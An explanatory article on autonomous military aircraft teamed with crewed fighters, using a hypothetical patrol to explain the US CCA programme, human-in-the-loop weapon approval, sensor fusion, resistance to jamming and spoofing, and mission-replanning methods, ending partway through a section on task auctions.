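# Autonomous military platforms and manned-unmanned teams that adapt in real time

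## What adaptive platforms and crewed-uncrewed teams are

An autonomous platform is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel that can choose some of its own actions from what it senses, without a command for each. In a manned-unmanned team, these platforms share a mission with crewed vehicles, and people direct or supervise them. Air forces want these teams because an uncrewed jet can carry extra sensors and missiles ahead of a fighter, and losing one kills no pilot and costs much less than losing a fighter. The best-known programme is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a family of semi-autonomous jets that fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force ordered the first two types into production in June 2026.

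### One patrol

For example, a pilot in a crewed fighter might have two uncrewed jets, A and B, to search a block of sea 60 nautical miles by 40. In a single order, the pilot tells them to search the block, identify whatever they find, stay west of the line along its eastern edge, and fire only with the pilot's approval. A takes the northern half and B the southern.

Twenty minutes in, A's radar picks up an object that matches no known flight plan and is heading for the eastern line. Based on its speed and the strength of the echo, A's software rates it as probably a military jet. B turns north to look with its infrared camera, which leaves the southern half unsearched, and B's software rates the object as probably a small civil aircraft. Both reports reach the fighter. Before the pilot can answer, the team loses its data link, the radio connection that carries orders and sensor reports between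 its members. A and B can no longer receive anything from the fighter or each other. Each has limited fuel and an order that did not cover this situation.

### Automation, autonomy and the person in charge

Before the contact appeared, the two jets were mostly doing automated work. They flew parallel search legs at a set height, following steps that somebody had laid down in advance. Sending B to look at the contact was autonomy, because nobody had specified that turn beforehand and the software chose it over alternatives such as sending A or continuing the search. The difference between automation and autonomy is one of degree, and it can vary by function within the same aircraft, so a jet may have a lot of autonomy in choosing its route and none in using a weapon.

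Engineers describe the work of each jet as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. B's software takes in camera and radar reports and the jet's own position and fuel level. It uses these to keep a track of the contact, a running estimate of its position, movement and identity. It then checks possible next actions against the order and the mission's limits, and B turns, points its camera or sends a report. A turn changes what the camera can see, so the loop starts again.

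Two layers of software run loops of this kind at very different speeds. Flight autonomy keeps the vehicle flying safely and carries out manoeuvres, correcting the controls many times a second. Mission autonomy chooses the manoeuvres and tasks needed to carry out the order, and may need to update its choices only every few seconds. When B goes north, mission autonomy has chosen the turn, and flight autonomy holds the speed, height and angle of bank during it.

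The crash of a YFQ-42A, the CCA that General Atomics builds, in the California desert in April 2026 shows why the split matters. The company and the Air Force traced the loss to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The autopilot is part of flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software that other companies were writing. Mission software can't make up for an autopilot that has the aircraft's weight wrong, however good its tactics are. Test flights resumed after about six weeks with a corrected autopilot. Anyone responsible for such an aircraft needs to know which layer failed, since a different firm may have written each.

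The Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous. Defence Leaders' *US Air Force Fires Live Missile from Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a trade-press account of a July 2026 test, reports that the programme's aircraft cannot use weapons autonomously. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, as saying that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true because a person authorises the shot and sets its limits, and the aircraft then carries out the steps of taking it. The U.S. Air Force's own summary of the test describes retaining "human oversight for weapon release", which is less specific than saying that a person approves every shot.

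In an autonomous mode, the machine chooses actions as well as carrying them out. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by who selects the target. An aircraft can also use different modes for different tasks at the same time. In the patrol, A and B divide the search and replan their routes autonomously, but the order reserves firing for the pilot.

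A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. The pilot is in the loop for weapons and on the loop for the search, and so can call B back south but does not have to approve its turn. While the link works, the two arrangements differ mainly in workload. If the link fails, an action that needs approval cannot go ahead, provided the software enforces the rule, but an action that was only being supervised continues unsupervised. Commanders therefore have to decide before take-off which actions need approval and which need only supervision.

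### Changing a plan and learning

People use "adapts in real time" for two things that buyers and testers should distinguish. One is replanning, which means changing the route or the sequence of tasks during a mission because the inputs have changed. When B leaves its half of the block, it has new inputs, but its rules for turning inputs into actions are the same. If the contact had turned up ten minutes earlier in the same circumstances, the software would have applied those same rules.

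A platform that learns can change after it has been tested. Suppose B's software learned from the disputed contact and from then on gave its camera more weight than A's radar. B would land as a different system from the one that took off and from the one the testers had approved. Two jets that were identical when they left the factory could behave differently after a month of flying, and a test of one would then be weaker evidence about the other.

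Many of the rules on board may well have been learned before the flight. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that engineers obtain by training instead of writing it by hand. They can train it in simulation, freeze it, test the frozen version and load that version onto the aircraft. After a flight, they can use its lessons to train and test a new version. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* strongly emphasizes "easily updatable software", and updating software between flights requires no learning in the air.

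Some quantities have to change in flight. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and a track changes with each new report. The tested rules include the method for updating these numbers, so the system is still the one that was tested. A controller that retunes itself in flight is a less clear case, and a buyer can reasonably ask which of its values may change, by how much, and whether the tests covered the whole range.

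### From drone video to wingman aircraft

The first teams required much less of the uncrewed aircraft. Helicopter crews wanted to see beyond the next ridge, and a drone was already observing the area. NATO's STANAG 4586, a 2002 standard that lets different control stations work with different uncrewed aircraft, sorts such arrangements into five levels of interoperability, each giving the controlling crew more access than the one before.

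| Level | What the crew can do | In the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the uncrewed aircraft's sensor data indirectly, through another station | A ground station forwards A's radar picture to the fighter |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the aircraft | A sends its radar picture straight to the fighter |
| 3 | Also control the sensors | The pilot points B's camera |
| 4 | Also control the aircraft in flight, but not its launch and recovery | The pilot sends B north |
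| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery | The pilot also has B take off and land |

US Army Apache helicopter crews first received video directly from drones, which is level 2. The later AH-64E model also let a crew steer the drone and its camera, which is level 4. The Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an Australian wingman jet, also fits level 4 in typical use. An operator on the ground oversees the take-off, then hands the aircraft to the crew of a fighter or a radar plane, who give it its tasks.

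The levels measure access and are a poor guide to autonomy. An Apache crew sending a drone from point to point and a fighter pilot ordering an uncrewed jet to search a whole block of sea are both at level 4. The wingman concept required each order to cover more, because one of an Apache's two crew members can manage a drone, whereas the pilot of a single-seat fighter has to fly the aircraft and may also be in combat.

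Flight tests worked up to that kind of order in stages. *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) Test Enables Formation Flight with Fifth-Generation Fighters*, a page from the drone's maker, Kratos, describes an F-22 and an F-35 joining up on the wings of an XQ-58 that continued to fly autonomously. The test is evidence that the aircraft can fly safely close together, but the page gives no sign that either pilot was directing the drone. FlightGlobal reported that in October 2025 an F-22 teamed up with an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for the new types. The orders in such trials had become fairly broad. EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20* lists tactical manoeuvres, changes of waypoint, a combat air patrol and the engagement of an airborne threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics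 Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes another test, announced by General Atomics in May 2026, in which an F-35 worked with an MQ-20. Much of this information comes from the companies selling the equipment, so it is better evidence that the drones received the orders than of how well they carried them out.

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of the actual production designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which onboard software interpreted to carry out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. A Taiwanese report, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026), states that the fighter directed only one drone, and that an F-35 seen flying with the same type a month earlier had given it no orders in flight. Photographs of a fighter and a drone side by side are therefore weak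 evidence of a team. The imaginary patrol is also harder than this demonstration, because it involves two jets to direct, a disputed contact and a failed link.

### Teams in late 2026

The United States has gone furthest towards buying such aircraft in quantity. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish developing and produce the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. (The "Y" in the earlier names marks a prototype.) Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the contracts cover the first three production lots and that the service wants at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The split between the two firms is undisclosed. The price is classified, but officials said they were meeting a target of about a third of the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General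 Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, calculated that this would be under $30 million each. They also reported that the first batch is intended for air superiority and has a combat radius of 700 nautical miles.

The U.S. Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately from the airframes. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won money for a first six-month phase. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of the people who fly with it. It relies on a common software architecture to let one company's product run on another's aircraft. The service has therefore committed to the airframes about a year before it plans to choose the software that will make them useful in a team. This keeps the software firms competing, but nobody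 can yet judge the finished combination.

Small-scale production has begun. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by the end of July the first Ohio-built FQ-44A had left Anduril's line and General Atomics had started manufacturing its type. Ambitions have grown faster than production. Stassis gives a target of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000. Both types have flown and fired missiles in tests, and the YFQ-44A has taken part in an exercise that the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes as operator-driven. They are still test and early production aircraft, and neither type has been used in combat. Another American design, Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue, had flown by early October (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft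 Has Flown*). The Marine Corps has chosen a version of the XQ-58 as its first wingman.

Australia's MQ-28 has the longer flying record. It first flew in February 2021, and in December 2025 it shot down a target drone while working with a crewed fighter and a radar plane. The operator on the radar plane gave it only four main commands. Australia has since ordered six more aircraft of an operational standard, but it does not expect the type to be ready for service until 2028. Turkey's Kızılelma, a larger uncrewed fighter, has also shot down an aerial target, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) groups its test with the Australian and American ones. Such hits are good evidence about the aircraft, its radar and its missile, but the four commands in the Australian test are more informative about how much direction a crewed partner can give it.

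The public evidence on China consists mostly of aircraft on display. The FH-97A's maker presented it in 2022 as a companion for the J-20 fighter, but by 2026 no photo or video had confirmed a first flight. Four new stealthy uncrewed designs appeared in the Beijing parade of September 2025. China has also built a two-seat J-20, and analysts expect the person in the back seat to manage uncrewed aircraft, which would be a sensible answer to the workload problem. Parades show that a country can build airframes, but not what the software can do or whether a J-20 crew can direct the aircraft in flight.

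Uncrewed platforms on land and at sea have seen more use in war but have less autonomy. Ukraine's forces use uncrewed ground vehicles to carry supplies forward and casualties back, and their uncrewed boats have hit Russian warships in the Black Sea. Operators steer most of these machines by remote control. Estonian soldiers took the THeMIS, a tracked uncrewed carrier, on operations in Mali in 2019. The US Navy came closer to a team in the sense used here in 2023, when it sent four ships that can sail without a crew across the Pacific to work with crewed warships. Australia is buying the Ghost Shark, an autonomous submarine. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a vessel of that kind operates for most of its mission as A and B do after their link has failed.

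## Combining many inputs into one picture

Just before the link failed, the fighter received reports from A and B, one describing a probable military jet and the other a probable small civil aircraft. Its software must merge them into a single track or determine that it can't. This process, called sensor fusion, combines reports from several sensors into one estimate with a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty matters as much as the estimate because the fighter's next turn, and any request to fire, should depend on how reliable the picture is.

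### Lining up the reports

Jet A measures the contact's position relative to itself, and jet B measures the contact's direction relative to itself. To compare the measurements, the software converts both to a common map, using each jet's position and orientation at the time and the exact way its sensor is mounted in the airframe. Small angular errors matter at long range. If A's radar points one milliradian (about a seventeenth of a degree) off its assumed direction, a contact 40 nautical miles away appears about 74 m to one side. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on Stanford University courses, warn that temperature changes, wear and software updates can all shift a sensor's alignment, so a single factory calibration is not enough.

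Reports also have to line up in time. If B's report on an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes two seconds to arrive and the software treats it as current, the track jumps back 500 m. Each message needs to include the time of the measurement. For late reports, Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a short history of estimates. The software returns to the time of the measurement, inserts the report, and reprocesses the later reports in order. If a report is older than the stored history, the software can discard it or use it with a larger stated error.

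Next, the software decides which reports belong to which object. It predicts where each tracked object should be at the time of a new report and draws a region around that point, called a gate. Only reports inside the gate can update that object's track. When several aircraft are close together, the simplest method chooses the pairings with the smallest total distance between reports and predicted positions. More careful methods spread the update over all plausible pairings, or keep several versions of events until later reports show which is right.

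Pairing sensor reports with the wrong aircraft can kill people. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes a track swap, in which two nearby aircraft exchange their streams of reports. If the software had already labelled one hostile and the other friendly, the labels are now reversed, and a missile goes to the friendly aircraft while the hostile one flies on. A stricter gate makes swaps less likely but creates dual tracks, where one aircraft appears as two. Operators then lose confidence in the picture or fire at the same target twice. More accurate tracks help with both problems, because a strict gate can then still accept the right reports.

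The dispute in the patrol may be a matching problem. If a jet and a light aircraft are a few miles apart, A and B could each be right about a different one, and a merged report would describe an aircraft that doesn't exist.

### Weighting by certainty

Suppose that the reports do match. A puts the contact 20.0 km west of the eastern line, with a standard error of 100 m, and B puts it 20.4 km west, with a standard error of 300 m. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the square of each error. The squares are in the ratio 1 to 9, so A's report gets a weight of 0.9 and B's gets 0.1. The combined position is 20.04 km west of the line. Its standard error follows from

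$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{100^2}+\frac{1}{300^2}$$

which gives about 95 m.

That is only 5 m better than A's report alone. The gain is much larger when each sensor is imprecise in a different direction. Bath notes that a radar on a ship or aircraft can easily measure range to within 20 feet but measures angle much less precisely. Two radars with well-separated views can cut the region of uncertainty by a factor of ten or more.

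The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking, applies this weighting each time a report arrives. It predicts where the contact should be now, then corrects the prediction with the new report. The prediction's error grows while no reports arrive, because the contact might turn or change speed. If that error has grown to 300 m when a report with a 100 m error comes in, the report gets a weight of 0.9 and the prediction 0.1. After a steady run of good reports, the prediction's error is smaller, so one odd report hardly moves the track.

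How fast the error should grow depends on how the contact can move. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If it is an aeroplane, it must still be somewhere in east Asia, and if it has been heading west, it is probably around Wuhan.

All of this relies on each sensor's error estimate being correct. Suppose B's software reports an error of 100 m when the true figure is 300 m. The filter then gives A and B equal weight and calculates a combined error of 71 m. The true error is 158 m, worse than using A alone. Gammelli and colleagues warn that neural networks' confidence estimates are often wrong, and recommend using data from outside the training set to correct them before a filter uses them. The accuracy of a sensor's error estimates therefore matters as much to a buyer as the accuracy of its reports.

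### Estimating identity

Software can average two positions, but not two identities such as "military jet" and "small civil aircraft". To estimate identity, it can use Bayes' rule, which starts with how common each kind of contact is and then adjusts for how well each kind would explain the evidence.

For example, suppose 1 contact in 10 in this area is hostile, and a sensor flags 90% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the sensor flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 135 flagged contacts are hostile, and a contact flagged once has a 67% probability of being hostile. A third of the flagged contacts are harmless, even though the sensor flags only 5% of harmless contacts.

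The calculation is quicker in odds. Before any evidence, the odds that the contact is hostile are 1 to 9. A flag is 18 times as likely from a hostile contact as from a harmless one, so one flag raises the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also flags the contact, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or 97%. If the second sensor looks and does not flag the contact, as in a dispute like the one between A and B, the probability falls from 67% to 17%.

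The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 1 contact in 100 is hostile, the same single flag means a 15% chance that the contact is hostile, instead of 67%. Somebody has to choose the starting figure for each area and keep it current. A team that moves from a war zone to a busy civil air route without updating the figure will overestimate the chance that each flagged airliner is hostile, even if its sensors work as designed.

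A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence there is or whether it conflicts. In this example, a contact that nobody has examined has a probability of 10%, and one on which two good sensors disagree has a similar probability, 17%, but the second urgently needs another look. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that an automated system must convey ambiguity and ignorance as well as uncertainty, since evidence about identity is often sparse.

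### When the same evidence arrives twice

Suppose A flags the contact and sends the flag to both the fighter and B. B then passes it to the fighter as part of its own track. The fighter has received two flags, but only one sensor has flagged the contact, so the probability should stay at 67%. Software that treats the second message as new evidence will show 97%. If a third copy arrives through a radar plane, the software will show 99.8%.

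Double counting similarly distorts position estimates. If the software counts A's report, accurate to 100 m, a hundred times, it calculates an error of 10 m while the true error remains 100 m. A new report from another aircraft, also accurate to 100 m, then gets a weight of about 1% and barely corrects the track. A networked team can therefore become very confident in a wrong position even when every sensor is working.

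Labels showing each report's source and time let the receiver discard exact copies. But once B has blended A's report into its own estimate, a label on the result can't separate the two. Errors in different estimates can also be correlated even if nobody forwards anything. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common models of motion among the causes. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) describes trackers that begin with the same first fix on a drone and then use only their own observations. Their errors may still be correlated because each tracker inherits any mistake in that fix.

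One remedy is for each platform to send only the information it has gained since the team last shared a common estimate. Gammelli and colleagues show that the receiver can add up these increments and get the same estimate as it would from all the original measurements. But the platforms must all start from the same estimate, and lost messages can leave aircraft with different ones.

Covariance intersection is a cautious rule for cases in which nobody knows how far the errors are linked. Ordinary fusion adds the full certainty of both estimates, where certainty is one over the squared error. Covariance intersection gives each estimate a share, and the shares add up to one:

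$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\omega}{\sigma_A^2}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_B^2}$$

The software chooses the share $\omega$, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. If B's estimate is a copy of A's, the shares add up to one copy, so the stated error doesn't change. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance (squared error) of 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, whereas covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

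With the 100 m and 300 m reports, the rule keeps A's report and gives up the 5 m gain. It does better in two dimensions. Suppose A's estimate is good to 100 m north to south and 300 m east to west, and B's is the other way round. Equal shares then give 134 m in both directions. Ordinary fusion would put the error at 95 m, but 134 m is still much better than the 300 m each aircraft has in its weak direction.

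The rule guarantees that the combined estimate won't understate its error, however the inputs are correlated, as long as no input understates its own error. It doesn't protect against a false report. It also wastes information when the reports are independent. In the identity example, equal shares would keep the probability at 67% even after an independent second flag. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlations as mature, and fusion with partial knowledge as an active research area.

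The NATO standard *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on fusing data from sources that depend on one another. Anyone accepting a team into service should ask which messages its software treats as independent, and why.

### What to send and where to combine it

An aircraft can share raw sensor data, features or finished tracks. Features are compact descriptions that a neural network extracts from an image or radar return. Raw data preserves the most detail, including faint objects that show up only in the combined data from two sensors, but it needs a lot of radio capacity and very precise alignment. Features take less capacity and keep much of the detail. Tracks take the least, but if the sending aircraft's software has dismissed a weak echo as noise, the receiving aircraft has no chance to confirm it.

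Gammelli and colleagues suggest fusing features within a vehicle and exchanging results such as tracks between vehicles. Exchanging results suits a fleet whose software comes from competing firms, because a neural network trained on one company's features generally can't use another's.

A radar can also send individual detections, an option between raw data and tracks. Bath compared the message sizes for radars that measure range, bearing and elevation.

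| What a platform sends | Numbers per update | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Single measurements | 6 | Each measured position and its error |
| Full tracks | 33 | Position, velocity and a full account of their errors |
| Shortened tracks | 15 | Position, velocity and a simplified account of their errors |
| Only the best available track | About 6 | One platform's track with a rough grade for accuracy |

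Measurements are shorter than full tracks because the receiver can work out the track's errors itself. They also work better against a target that manoeuvres. With two identical radars, sharing measurements doubles the update rate and cuts the track's lag behind a turning target to a quarter, while sharing tracks leaves the lag unchanged. For an object that can't manoeuvre, the two methods perform about equally if the messages are the same length. When the radars have alignment errors that can't be removed, Bath prefers to build a separate track from each radar before matching them. The last row shows how Link 16, a widely used military data link, saves capacity. The units agree on which one has the best track, and only that unit reports it.

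The team must also decide where to combine its inputs. With central fusion, every platform sends its reports to one place, which makes the best use of the evidence and makes late reports easier to handle. But it needs the most capacity, and the team loses the shared picture if it loses the centre. With distributed fusion, platforms exchange information and each builds its own picture. The picture survives the loss of any one member, but double counting is harder to prevent.

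The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability avoids part of this trade-off. Ships and aircraft share their radar measurements, and according to the Navy, each unit processes them with identical software, so all units display the same tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) describes how, if one ship's radar loses an aircraft, the track continues on data from the other units. The network has to carry all those measurements promptly. Bath estimated that it can lose no more than about 0.1% to 1% of messages before the radios limit tracking quality.

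The programme reached full operational capability in 2005, but there is little evidence about how well newer versions of the system work. *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, the fiscal year 2024 review by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), found too little data to judge the effectiveness of three ship variants. During a December 2023 test on a Zumwalt-class destroyer, equipment on a supporting unit failed, so the testers could not evaluate how the system distributed data. Testing fusion between platforms requires several working platforms at once, which makes it expensive and easy to postpone.

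### Noticing an input that no longer fits

The Kalman filter can also use its prediction to check each new report. If the predicted position has an error of 95 m and the radar's error is 100 m, the difference between the predicted and reported positions should have a standard error of about 138 m. Roughly 99% of good reports will fall within 355 m of the prediction. The filter should reject a report 500 m away or give it much less weight.

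A single failure may be chance, so the software also needs a running score for each sensor. The software divides each difference by its expected size, squares the result, and averages the squares over time. For a single coordinate, the average should be about 1. An average of 3 over several minutes points to a fault, even if most of the individual reports passed. This check can catch a camera that has slowly slipped out of alignment.

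The software then has to find the cause of the mismatch. If the contact has turned sharply, every sensor's reports should differ from the prediction in the same way. If only one sensor's reports differ, that sensor is probably at fault. With just two sensors, the software may detect that one is wrong without being able to tell which, and it needs a third source or another look from a different angle. The check can also reject reports that would have corrected a track, if the track is already wrong or has become overconfident through double counting.

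Gammelli and colleagues describe two responses to a failing sensor. If its reports have become noisy, the software should increase their stated error so that they count for less. If they are off by a constant amount, it can estimate the offset and subtract it. In their example, a camera's reports start to fail the check during a storm while the radar's remain normal. The software relies more on the radar, keeps checking the camera, and restores its weight when the rain clears. Until then, the combined estimate should show a larger error because the camera is contributing less. A system that dropped the camera but kept displaying the old error would give the pilot and the planning software an estimate that looked more accurate than it was.

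### Jamming, false signals and decoys

Jamming makes reports noisier or blocks them. A well-designed filter then increases its stated error, so the team knows it has lost information. The danger is software that keeps displaying the last good estimate as if it were current.

False signals do more harm because they can move the estimate while its stated error stays small. A large, sudden jump will usually fail the check against the prediction, but a false position that shifts gradually may pass each time and pull the track along with it. False identity reports can also distort the odds, and the broadcasts that civil ships use to identify themselves are easy to falsify. A flag from a source that an opponent can imitate should be given a much smaller factor than 18.

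Sensors may locate a decoy correctly but misidentify it. More sensors don't necessarily help, because a decoy that resembles a military jet to one radar may fool another radar for the same reason. Their two flags are then not independent, so the 97% figure is wrong again. A sensor that measures something else, such as heat or the way the object moves, is more likely to expose the decoy.

### Tests with a damaged or misled sensor

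Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a system with two kinds of sensor can fall back on one when the other fails. They used five published models that combine cameras and radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They altered one sensor's data at a time in recorded road scenes, with eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance.

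The camera disturbances reduced accuracy much more than the radar disturbances did. The mildest setting of one type of motion blur cut one model's detection score by 20% and the other's by 14%. It also raised the average distance error by 251% in the worst-affected of three models and by roughly 40% to 100% in the other two. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered both detection scores by less than 3% and raised the distance errors by about 2% to 4%.

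The models barely reacted when most of their radar data disappeared, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to dependence on the camera. The software was probably getting little from the radar in the first place, which also explains why the radar could not compensate when the camera failed. These were road vehicles looking at nearby objects, and a combat jet may rely far more on radar, so the percentages are weak evidence about A or B. The method transfers well, though. A buyer can ask a supplier to degrade each sensor in turn and show how the accuracy and the stated error both change.

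Weather often affects several sensors at once. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses a test set for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In this set, simulated fog, rain, snow and sunlight degrade both sensors, and night degrades only the camera. The paper's training method hides the camera in a quarter of cases and the lidar in another quarter, so that the software learns to work with either one alone.

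*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites a benchmark with ten kinds of degradation, in which robustness depended strongly on how the sensors were combined. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites earlier work in which dirt, raindrops and fog badly degraded camera-based perception, and which pointed to the benefit of adding lidar and radar. But having several kinds of sensor on board doesn't show that a system gets this benefit unless it has been tested with one of them impaired.

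### Finding one's own position without satellites

A jet can't place a contact on the map more accurately than it can place itself. Suppose B's position has an error of 200 m and its measurement of the contact adds an independent error of 100 m. The contact's position then has an error of about 224 m. Averaging a hundred measurements could reduce the measurement error to 10 m, but the total would still be about 200 m, because every measurement shares the error in B's position.

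Aircraft usually combine satellite navigation with an inertial system, which measures accelerations and turns and adds them up from a known starting point. The inertial system updates quickly and needs no outside signal, but its small errors accumulate until satellite fixes correct them. When the fixes stop, the filter that combines the two sources can continue on inertial data alone, but its estimate of the position error should grow until another source corrects the position. Cameras can help by tracking features on the ground, though open sea has very few.

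The inertial system can also help expose false satellite signals. If the satellite receiver reports a sudden move that the accelerometers did not register, the software should treat the receiver as unreliable. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds such checks less effective against subtle deception. A false position that moves slowly enough can look like ordinary inertial drift, and the filter may then use it to "correct" a good inertial estimate.

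Teammates can provide another reference by measuring the distances between them. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes a swarm in which some drones have known positions and the others locate themselves by ranging. Two drones that used the same reference share its errors, so a range between them isn't a fully independent check. The design therefore uses a form of covariance intersection that allows for correlation between the drones' position errors but treats the noise in the range measurement as independent.

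If neither A nor B has an outside reference, measuring the distance between them cannot reveal a drift that moves both in the same direction. They could agree on where the contact is relative to them and both be wrong about which side of the eastern line they are on.

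## Choosing how the machine changes its plan

B turned north to look at the contact because its mission autonomy had replanned. Engineers can use several methods to build software that makes such a decision, and these differ in what triggers a change, how much an inspector can check on the ground, and how they fail. One aircraft may use several of them. For example, a written rule might flag a contact for a closer look, an auction might select which aircraft goes, and an optimiser might draw the route. A buyer therefore needs to know which method is used for each decision.

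### State machines and behaviour trees

A state machine is a set of modes with rules for moving between them. B's might have four modes: search, investigate, hold and return. An unidentified contact moves B from search to investigate, and low fuel moves it from any mode to return. An event that has no rule doesn't change the plan.

An inspector can print the whole design as a table, with a row for each mode and a column for each event. Four modes and six events make 24 boxes, and the designers should have filled in every one. Suppose they wrote "if the link fails, keep searching" for search mode but left the link-failure box empty for investigate mode. If the link fails while B is investigating, B keeps circling the contact until it runs low on fuel and returns home, and nobody searches the southern half. Gaps like this are harder to spot in larger tables, such as one with 20 modes and 30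 events, which has 600 boxes.

Even with a complete table, the machine can keep switching plans when an estimate hovers near a threshold. If B investigates whenever a contact is more than 60% likely to be hostile and resumes its search below 60%, an estimate that wavers between 58% and 62% will make it alternate between the two. The usual fix is to set two thresholds, so that B starts investigating at 60% and stops only when the estimate falls to 40%.

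A behaviour tree arranges similar rules in order of priority. Several times a second, the software runs through the branches from the top and acts on the first one that applies. B's tree might be:

1. If fuel is low, return.
2. If the link has failed, follow the lost-link orders.
3. If the team has assigned B a contact, investigate it.
4. Otherwise, search.

The plan changes as soon as a higher branch starts to apply. This closes the lost-link gap, because the lost-link branch sits above the one for investigating. A branch can also hold a series of steps, such as flying into camera range, pointing the camera and reporting. Each step returns success, failure or "still running". If a step fails because cloud blocks the camera, the software can try the radar instead.

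An inspector can read the tree to confirm that no other branch overrides the fuel rule. The typical faults are branches in the wrong order and low-priority branches that never run. For example, if contacts keep appearing, B may never go back to searching.

### Planning a few minutes ahead, over and over

An optimiser can choose among thousands of possible routes, a task for which written rules are clumsy. It starts from the current picture, predicts where each candidate plan would lead over the next few minutes, discards those that break a limit, and picks the one with the best score from the rest. The aircraft flies only the first few seconds of that plan before the software repeats the calculation with newer inputs. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning or model predictive control. The plan can change in any cycle, without a special event to trigger it.

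Suppose B's software gives 1 point for each minute of searching and 10 points for identifying a contact. Turning north would take 8 minutes in all, so B turns because it would give up 8 points to gain 10. If haze cuts the chance of a successful identification to 70%, the detour is worth only 7 points and B stays south. If the designers had set an identification at 12 points, B would go even in the haze, since 70% of 12 is 8.4. Whoever picks these numbers is making a tactical decision, and a commander should know about it.

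How far ahead the software looks also affects which plan it chooses. Suppose B would identify the contact six minutes into the detour, but the software looks only five minutes ahead. It then counts five lost minutes and no gain for every version of the detour, so B never turns north, however many points an identification is worth. A short look-ahead can also leave an aircraft without enough fuel to get home, unless the designers require every plan to end with enough.

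An inspector can check the scoring rule, the limits, the model of the aircraft and the longest time the calculation can take. Nobody can list all the resulting plans in advance, so testers have to run the software through many simulated situations and look for strange choices. They should also check what it does when no plan satisfies every limit, or when time runs out before it has an answer. A sensible design keeps a simple plan in reserve, such as a holding pattern. When two plans have nearly equal scores, the software can switch back and forth between them, as it can with a single threshold. In the example, the better plan changes whenever the chance of identification crosses 80%. Designers often deduct a few points from the score of any plan that differs from the current one, so that B turns only for a clear improvement.

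### Sharing tasks by auction

A team also has to decide which aircraft does each task. In an auction, each aircraft bids the time or fuel it estimates a task would take, and the lowest bid wins. A new task, a lost aircraft or a large change in these estimates triggers another round. One aircraft can act as auctioneer, or all of them can exchange their best bids until they agree on the assignments.

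Say that A and B have three areas left to search.

| Area | Cost to A | Cost to B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | A |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | B |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | B |

A takes area 1, and B takes areas 2 and 3. Their combined flying time is 15 minutes, and the search ends after 11 minutes, when B finishes. No other division of the work needs less flying or ends sooner.

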